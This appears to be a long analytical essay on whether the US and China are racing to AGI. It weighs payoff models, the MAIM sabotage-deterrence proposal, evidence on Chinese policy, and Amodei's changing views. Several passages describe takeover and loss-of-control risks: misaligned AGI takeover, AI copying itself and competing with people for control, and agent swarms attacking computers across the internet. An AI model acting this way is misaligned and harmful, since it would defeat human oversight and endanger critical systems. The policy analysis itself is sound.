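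The last danger is to liberal democracy, which an American project would supposedly defend. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, perhaps a company or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could stage a coup much more easily. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt that a hurried, secret project could work out how to build such a system.

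The winner has to survive all three. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, which is an invented figure, it would have a 51% chance of surviving them all.

A supporter of racing can accept that the prize is real and still doubt that the race would lead to war. The best reply is that China would see the project and expect to lose, but would not attack for fear of nuclear retaliation. No two nuclear powers have yet fought a major war directly. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and that an attack might not destroy the programme. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of retaliation will deter a country less if it already expects to lose everything, so this reply is weaker for supporters who think the prize would be decisive.

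The supporter has to accept that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic but can dispute how likely it is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood. Faster progress raises the risk, but their argument can't establish whether it rises from 0.1% to 1% or from 10% to 60%. Aschenbrenner hoped that America would build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. That is a sensible use of a lead, but China would also be most tempted to attack when America had a comfortable, visible lead.

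Mutual restraint creates neither the risk that America becomes a dictatorship after winning a race nor the risk that China, which already is one, wins. Supporters of a race can say that America only might become a dictatorship, which is a good reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but not to prefer racing over restraint.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman say the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it thinks the other will. Many supporters of racing would agree that mutual restraint is best but say it is impossible because each country would cheat. That argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

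An illustrative example shows what decides between them. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to each country, a win for the rival is worth −10, a catastrophe is worth −100, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if one country races and *q* the chance if both do. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The expected values are then:

- Racing alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
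- Holding back while the rival races: −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = −10 − 90*p*
- Both racing: −100*q*, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out

Racing alone beats mutual restraint only if 10 − 110*p* is above 0, which means that *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

| *p* | *q* | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 4.5 | −10 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
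| 20% | 25% | 0 | −12 | −25 | −28 | Trust dilemma |
| 20% | 30% | 0 | −12 | −30 | −28 | Restraint is always best |

At 5%, both countries race and end up with −10 when they could have had 0. At 20% and 25%, neither wants to race alone, but each would race if the other did. In the last row, a second racer adds so much danger that a country does better by holding back even if its rival races. With *p* at 20%, this happens once *q* passes 28%.

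So the dispute is largely about *p*. Two people can agree about China, the value of winning and how bad a catastrophe would be, yet still see different games if one puts *p* at 5% and the other at 20%. Katzke and Futerman write that even a mild preference for mutual restraint is enough for their conclusion. That is true, but someone who puts *p* at 5% would rather race alone than have mutual restraint.

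Each country's choice also depends on what it believes about the other's estimate. Suppose American leaders accept the middle row and Chinese leaders accept the top one. China will race whatever America does. If American leaders know this, they will race too, since −25 is better than −28, even though they would have kept an agreement. A trust dilemma can end well only if both governments think the risk is high and each knows the other does.

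Katzke and Futerman argue that neither country needs to be certain that the other will hold back, so checks on compliance could be far from perfect. This holds in the middle row, where a country does better to hold back if it is more than 20% confident that its rival will. But at 10% and 15%, which also produce a trust dilemma, it needs to be more than 80% confident.

One of the paper's examples requires even more confidence in the rival. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as being as bad as losing control, so it builds its own, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. The paper uses this example to show that a government could rationally risk human extinction. The example also shows that a government might race even if it thinks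 its rival is 80% likely to hold back. Here the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy. Including them would lower that threshold, but the size of the change again depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

### Two later papers against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds more ways that winning the race could end badly. Besides a takeover by misaligned AGI and a preventive war, it considers the misuse of an AGI that obeys its owner, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Solving alignment would remove only the risk of takeover. If the five risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening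 would be about 23%, so someone who thought each of them unlikely could still put *p* well above 9%. Removing one risk can also make another worse. For example, an AGI that reliably obeys is more useful to a dictator.

They describe the race with four sets of payoffs, starting from the view of those who want to race and changing one number at a time:

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
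|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The paper acknowledges that only the order of the numbers matters. By that standard, the second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only with the final change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper leaves open how likely governments are to cooperate well enough to gain the extra 2, and this is its weakest part. It also understates its own case, because most of the dangers it lists would threaten a country racing alone, yet it never lowers the value of racing alone to reflect them.

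They also decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to do so, so their conclusion depends partly on China's intentions.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, gives a better account of how a war might start. Spies can count planes and missiles but can't measure the quality of an AI system, so both sides could go into a war believing they were stronger. A government might enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war. If AI seemed able to disarm a nuclear power, leaders might be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if it couldn't do so. These dangers don't depend on the winner gaining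 a decisive advantage, so they remain even if the winner would gain much less than Katzke and Futerman assumed.

Sarah Kreps, however, argues that speeding up the development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Her argument appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published with RAND. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might help governments monitor arms agreements and misjudge each other less often. But these benefits would come only once leaders had AGI and trusted its advice, while the temptation to attack would be greatest just before then.

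The first of their three risks, that America might lose the race, is a poor reason to stay out of it. If China is already racing, staying out makes a Chinese victory more likely. The risk is a reason not to race only if American racing would provoke China into a race it would not otherwise join. They also admit that the effects of AGI on international relations are very hard to predict, and that uncertainty must apply to their own warnings about war.

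They recommend that countries share what they learn about alignment, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. In the payoff example, though, cutting *p* from 20% to 5% and *q* from 25% to 10% turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that were going to race anyway would be better off, at −10 each instead of −25, but countries that had been holding back out of fear might start racing.

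### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear of a preventive attack and try to use it as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose an AGI Manhattan Project because they expect rivals to sabotage it. In their view, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They regard it as the default state of affairs and want governments to make it more stable.

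MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterwards, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. A state might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and fire missiles at data centres only as a last resort. To keep escalation under control, Hendrycks and colleagues propose better communication, ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, and data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

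Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60%).
- America backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance that MAIM's forecast is correct. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and America does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who recommends MAIM needs to consider both outcomes.

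Much of the criticism concerns how well each country can see what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which American officials notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. They could also miss a real project, because satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms like those that helped DeepSeek build R1. If progress is very fast, a government may have to choose between attacking on poor evidence and waiting until it is too late. The spying that MAIM requires would also help each side steal the other's research.

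Another difficulty, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is that security has to be strong enough to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. Delaney concludes that a country that wanted MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. An American president would probably struggle to convince Congress that the country's most important computers should stay open to Chinese hackers.

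There is also no clear line that would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is a single event, but a country can expand its data centres and automate its research a little at a time. Delaney reasonably replies that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, and the uncertainty still deters Russia. Small acts of sabotage could also show where a country's limits were before anyone fired a missile.

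Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise probably the most serious objection to deterrence through sabotage. Sabotage can slow down projects that need enormous data centres, but better chips and algorithms will eventually let someone build the same system with much less hardware. AI may also make computer networks so secure that cyberattacks stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. Deterrence would then become both less effective and more dangerous. They still don't reject it, because a race could also end in nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater.

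In reply to the critics, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that building superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is right, so flaws in MAIM don't make a Manhattan Project any safer. But a government that announces it will sabotage its rivals and trains people to do it may make a possible attack likely. The critics therefore have a good case against adopting MAIM as a policy, but a weaker one against it as a prediction of how a frightened government might behave.

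Some RAND researchers prefer to rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, and avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This strategy would do little to prevent loss of control, but a country can start on it alone, without knowing its rival's intentions.

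## Whether China is racing to AGI

Many arguments for an AGI Manhattan Project assume that China is already trying to build AGI first. If it is, American restraint might let China win, but an American crash programme could start a race if none is under way. Jacob Helberg presented the assumption as fact in 2024. Public evidence since then suggests that he was probably wrong, though that evidence is weaker than some of his critics imply.

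### What would make it a race

A race to AGI requires three things:

- Both governments are trying to build AGI, or are pushing their companies to build it.
- Each knows that the other is trying.
- Both believe that it matters a great deal who gets there first.

The United States and China are in a race to AGI only if both are trying to build it, each knows about the other's effort, and each thinks it important to finish first. A government that expected AGI to spread like electricity could accept coming second, because most of the gains would go to whoever used it best. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* suggests that whether there is a race depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle.

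Even the American government may not meet these conditions. Under Biden, senior officials privately gave Axios reporters the impression that every move was meant to stop China getting to AI first. Under Trump, opinion has been divided. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The White House has since set up a task force on superintelligence, so that view has presumably lost ground. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, even letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do that.

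Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI governance, thinks the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length on this point.

### What Chinese policy aims at

In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Transformer notes that the "AI Plus" initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet,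 which changed the world but didn't let the first country to have them dominate all the others.

In a Brookings commentary the month before, Chan had described China as running several AI races at once. One is for efficiency. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, so they build models that use only part of the network for each piece of text, and they store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Another is for users. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

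They are also competing in robotics. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a robot from another company, UBTech, that can change its own batteries, so it could work in a factory around the clock. Carnegie considers such private achievements central to Beijing's evolving AI strategy.

Some Chinese writers do want their country to win. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng urges the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. His plan is aggressive, but the contest is over customers, much like the one David Sacks wanted America to win.

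Spending is also much lower in China. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese startups, had raised around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft has put into OpenAI. The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which any serious state effort to build AGI would require, according to Transformer.

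The figures on spending and efficiency are weaker evidence of China's intentions than they seem. Chan explains that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity", because they lack chips and capital. A country short of both would behave in much the same way whether or not its leaders wanted AGI. Policy documents are better evidence, because a chip shortage doesn't stop a government from stating a goal. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but the goal is no longer missing from national policy.

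China's interest in robots is ambiguous too. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think a true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. For people who agree with them, robotics is a way of pursuing AGI, though probably a slow one, and it doesn't look much like a race to be first.

### The promoters of the race story

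Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. He adds that many who promote it benefit through investment, looser rules or political influence.

He and three others, including the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, have traced how technology companies have used the idea. Liu's article for Transformer gives many examples. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, had received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and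 even cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright restrictions on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose candidates whose policies might help China gain superiority in AI.

Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

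Because of the lobbying, the story's popularity in Washington is poor evidence that a race exists, but the lobbying is also little evidence of what Beijing is doing. Some of the promoters may also be sincere. Wang, for example, co-wrote the paper on deterrence by sabotage, which opposes an AGI Manhattan Project. The critics have connections too. Transformer acknowledges that its main funder also funded research groups that the article says helped shape Biden's policy.

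Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays did more than most to spread the idea of a race, did not claim in June 2024 that the Chinese government was already racing. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, discussed what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". Five months later, Helberg described the race as under way.

### Evidence that China may be racing

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say openly that they want to build AGI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about an NBC News report, describes Alibaba as publicly embracing superintelligence. It says this challenges the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*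 emphasises the hundreds of smaller Chinese companies competing to produce immediate benefits, but concedes that the big ones are also pursuing AGI.

Some Chinese companies also talk about recursive self-improvement. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If he is right, they may expect AGI to be a very valuable product but not to let the winner rule the world.

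A company's ambitions are not government policy. OpenAI had been pursuing AGI for years before anyone proposed that Congress fund it. But the Chinese state has more control over its companies than Washington has over American ones, and gives them a lot of help. Chan mentions a national venture capital fund of $138 billion, with robotics among its main targets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment. Money on this scale would help a country build AGI, but governments also spend heavily on industries simply because they expect economic growth.

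An older study, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, gives more direct evidence of intent. It describes work at some 30 organisations on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and links between brains and computers. The State Council had named all three fields in its 2017 plan, and according to the study, China sees the research as a step towards general AI. The state has therefore supported the goal for years, but supporting research towards AGI is very different from trying to reach it first.

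The most worrying possibility is that China's most advanced work is secret. Rendall and colleagues write that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Some milder signs of secrecy exist. Reuters reported, for example, that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. But a government that only wanted to protect commercial secrets would also have good reason to do that.

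A large Chinese AGI project would be as hard to conceal as the American project that Katzke and Futerman considered. If it took a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, companies such as Alibaba would have trouble getting enough. A small team working on better algorithms would be much easier to hide. The lack of visible signs is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge central project, but not against a small one. It also doesn't rule out China deciding next year to direct its existing companies towards a single goal.

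Most likely, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, the state supports them mainly for economic reasons, and China's leaders have not decided that they must build it first. That would not amount to a race between two states, though it would give those leaders a good starting position if they changed their minds.

### Beijing's signals in 2026

China's regulators have been planning for loss of control since before the Commission made its recommendation. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework. According to the framework, future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A year later, the cyberspace regulator published an expanded version that added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and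 made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

More practical rules followed in May 2026, when new guidelines on AI agents required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

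In September, American AI executives called for a slowdown. When a Reuters journalist asked about these calls on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing AI properly. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*, took this to mean that Beijing considered the calls nonsense.

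That reading goes too far. In his three-sentence answer, Guo neither mentioned a slowdown nor denied that AI could escape control, and he criticised vicious competition as well as fear-mongering. He may have suspected the motives of the people asking for the slowdown. China's state-run Global Times attacked Anthropic's proposal as a Cold War tactic, and officials in a country that is behind could easily see a pause as a way to keep it behind.

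The day before Guo spoke, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chinese officials were evidently worried about powerful American AI, and perhaps about powerful AI in general.

In mid-November, a few days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on the governance of AI. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that the essay may express the journal's view and not a change in policy, and that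 some Chinese readers take the original phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

Opponents of a race have welcomed such statements, which make it harder to claim that Beijing is indifferent to the danger. The statements are weaker evidence that China won't race. Anthropic, for example, has warned about loss of control for years while building some of the world's most capable models. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has more reason to fear AGI, but also more reason to care who builds it first. Chinese leaders have little reason to race if they think of AI as a new kind of electricity, but the *Qiushi* essay is a small sign that some people in the Party no longer see it that way.

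### How fear of a race can start one

A security dilemma occurs when one state's steps to protect itself make a rival less secure and provoke matching steps, even if neither state wants domination. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attackers have the advantage and when states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a data centre that trains models for hospitals can also train models for cyberattacks.

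A mistaken American belief that China is racing to AGI could lead China to start racing. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that the US wants AGI in order to dominate them, and would start their own crash programme if they thought the chance was above 50%. The US then builds a large, secure computing centre for scientific research. Chinese leaders judge that the US would be four times as likely to build it if it wanted domination as if it didn't. This raises the odds from 3:7 to 12:7, or a probability of about 63%, so China starts a secret crash programme. American officials discover it and conclude that China was racing all along.

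Reassurance can work the same way. If Washington did something four times as likely from a government that did *not* want to dominate China as from one that did, the probability that it wanted to dominate China would fall from 30% to about 10%. The step would have to involve a sacrifice or be easy to check, since a government planning to dominate China could also make friendly speeches.

Something similar has already happened with computer chips. Chan describes China as pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own, and says two sets of American restrictions greatly accelerated that effort. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chip manufacturer and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Biden then restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023,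 but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41% of it. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

This example provides evidence for both sides of the argument. It shows that Beijing will fund a crash programme when it feels threatened, as opponents of racing warn. It also shows that China can run one, and the programme will produce the chips an AGI project would need.

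So far, Beijing seems to have responded more to American actions than to American rhetoric. Sixteen months after the Commission publicly recommended a race to AGI, the new Five-Year Plan still committed China only to exploring AGI. But rhetoric can also make it harder to argue for safety within China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

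Supporters of racing can accept that China would react and still think that a bid for a decisive advantage is America's best way to ensure that its values prevail. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* sets out this position, then explains how a bid that looks worthwhile on its own can turn out badly once rivals' reactions are taken into account.

### A missile gap and a real secret

During the Cold War, Americans made both kinds of mistake about their rival. The missile gap, to which Lovely compared the Commission's claims, is the best-known case of seeing a race that the other side wasn't running. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. This was an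 estimate of what Soviet industry could produce, but politicians treated it as a forecast.

President Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he couldn't say so without revealing the flights. By September 1961, satellite pictures had helped lower the estimate to 10–25 launchers, which was still too high. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 1962 there was a large gap in America's favour, which was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba.

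It would be easy to repeat this mistake with AI. Chinese companies' ability to build excellent models is weak evidence that their government intends to reach AGI first. Khrushchev's boasts are also a reason not to take every Chinese executive who promises superintelligence at his word, since some of them need to impress investors.

Fear of a secret Soviet programme turned out to be justified in the case of biological weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviets then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but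 the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Anyone who relied on Soviet public statements about biological weapons would have been badly wrong for almost 20 years, so Chinese public statements about AI also deserve caution. Biopreparat shows how easily a state can hide military work inside a civilian industry. But the deception did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, and the United States could go without biological weapons because it had other ways to deter an attack. Being deceived about AGI could do far more harm if the first system were as powerful as supporters of racing expect.

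Soviet scientists also feared a secret rival. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured the sites where he expected to find their weapons programme in December 1991 and discovered that they didn't have one.

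## The objection that restraint gives the lead to rivals

The most common answer to FLI is that if America holds back, China will take the lead. This answer applies even if Chinese leaders haven't decided to race to AGI, because Chinese companies will eventually overtake America if they keep improving their models and America stops.

### The argument and its three targets

Supporters of the objection reason roughly as follows:

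1. Advanced AI will give great economic and military power to the country that leads in it.
2. China will go on developing AI if the United States stops.
3. A lead for an authoritarian government would be worse than the risks America runs by keeping its own lead.
4. So the United States must stay ahead.

The premises can all be fairly modest. The first doesn't require a decisive advantage, since lasting superiority in cyberattacks would be worrying enough. The second requires only that Beijing leaves its companies alone. Someone can accept the third and still take the dangers of AI seriously, because an American halt doesn't remove them if a Chinese company builds the same system a year later, perhaps with less care. The objection doesn't require a high opinion of the American government either, only the belief that voters, courts and journalists are more likely to correct its abuses than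 China's.

A country can stay ahead without going as fast as possible, and if its lead is long enough, it can slow down quite a lot.

The objection is strongest against unilateral restraint, where America slows down whatever China does. The second premise is irrelevant to mutual restraint, because nobody is proposing that America stop while China continues. The objector then has to argue that China would refuse an agreement or cheat on it. The objection hardly applies to people who only oppose an AGI Manhattan Project. American companies are ahead without one, so a supporter of the project would have to show that they will lose their lead unless the government takes over. Babin and many others who want to beat China don't believe that.

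FLI's critics have sometimes objected to a proposal it didn't make. Its 2023 letter called for a six-month pause that was verifiable and included "all key actors", which on a natural reading covers Chinese developers. Eric Schmidt told an Australian newspaper that he opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China". Bill Gates asked a better question in an interview with Reuters when he questioned whether every country would agree to stop.

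Dario Amodei objected to the pause for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that links to FLI's letter, he says that developers in 2023 would have had no good use for the extra time because the models were so weak. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which leaves China as his main reason for not stopping.

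### Aschenbrenner and the entente strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the version of the objection that comes closest to supporting the Commission's proposal. He compared the advantage he expected from superintelligence to the technological gap that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in 1991. He thought China could still win by stealing American algorithms and building power stations faster. He therefore wanted AI companies to tighten their security at once, and he expected the government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Under his plan, once America had a strong lead, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

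The entente strategy, which Amodei set out four months later in *Machines of Loving Grace*, relies on allies and private companies instead. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as a threat, and access to the benefits of AI as an incentive, to bring in more countries. Eventually even its worst enemies would be better off joining the coalition than resisting it.

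Tegmark wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some supporters of the entente strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argued that, whatever its ethics, the strategy was against America's own security interests. A writer for Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

That last criticism is partly unfair. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He wants to prohibit democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. His assumption that the coalition would keep to such limits once it had no serious rival is harder to defend.

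### How Amodei's position has changed

Amodei still wants democracies to lead, but he has changed his mind about what they should do with the lead. In January 2025 he co-wrote a Wall Street Journal article, Amodei (2025), that presented AI as a chance for America to establish "a historic advantage" through faster development and strong export controls. It predicted that AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027.

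A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he couldn't see how anyone could persuade or force them to stop. But he suggested that democracies could go a little more slowly if they denied China chips and chipmaking machines. That would give them a buffer of a few years, and they could "spend" some of it on building AI carefully.

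By September 2026 he wanted to start spending. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. His plan had three steps:

- Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
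- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

The essay also argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because slowing by more could let Chinese projects pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses this rule at length.

In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause would be "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. FLI had been calling for immediate limits on this, so he and Tegmark are much closer than they were in 2024. They still disagree, mainly about whether anyone can safely build AGI at all and what to do if China won't cooperate.

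### The White House and Congress

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promises to win the race but has no equivalent of Amodei's buffer. It recommends removing regulations, building data centres faster and selling full packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for research on understanding and controlling AI, but it treats safety as something to pursue without slowing down. It doesn't say what the government should do if the US falls behind.

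Officials and legislators made the objection more bluntly in 2026. In June, Senator Jim Banks told a hearing that the leading nation in AI would "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military advantage (*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, Quaggin, 2026). Two weeks later, he and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China was eroding America's lead (*US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, Quaggin, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (*America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, Seth, 2026). In September, he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

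Taken literally, Bessent's remark assumes the third premise instead of defending it. If nothing else matters, then the chance that an American AI escapes control doesn't matter either, and no amount of danger could justify slowing down. Amodei's version is better because it allows us to compare the two dangers.

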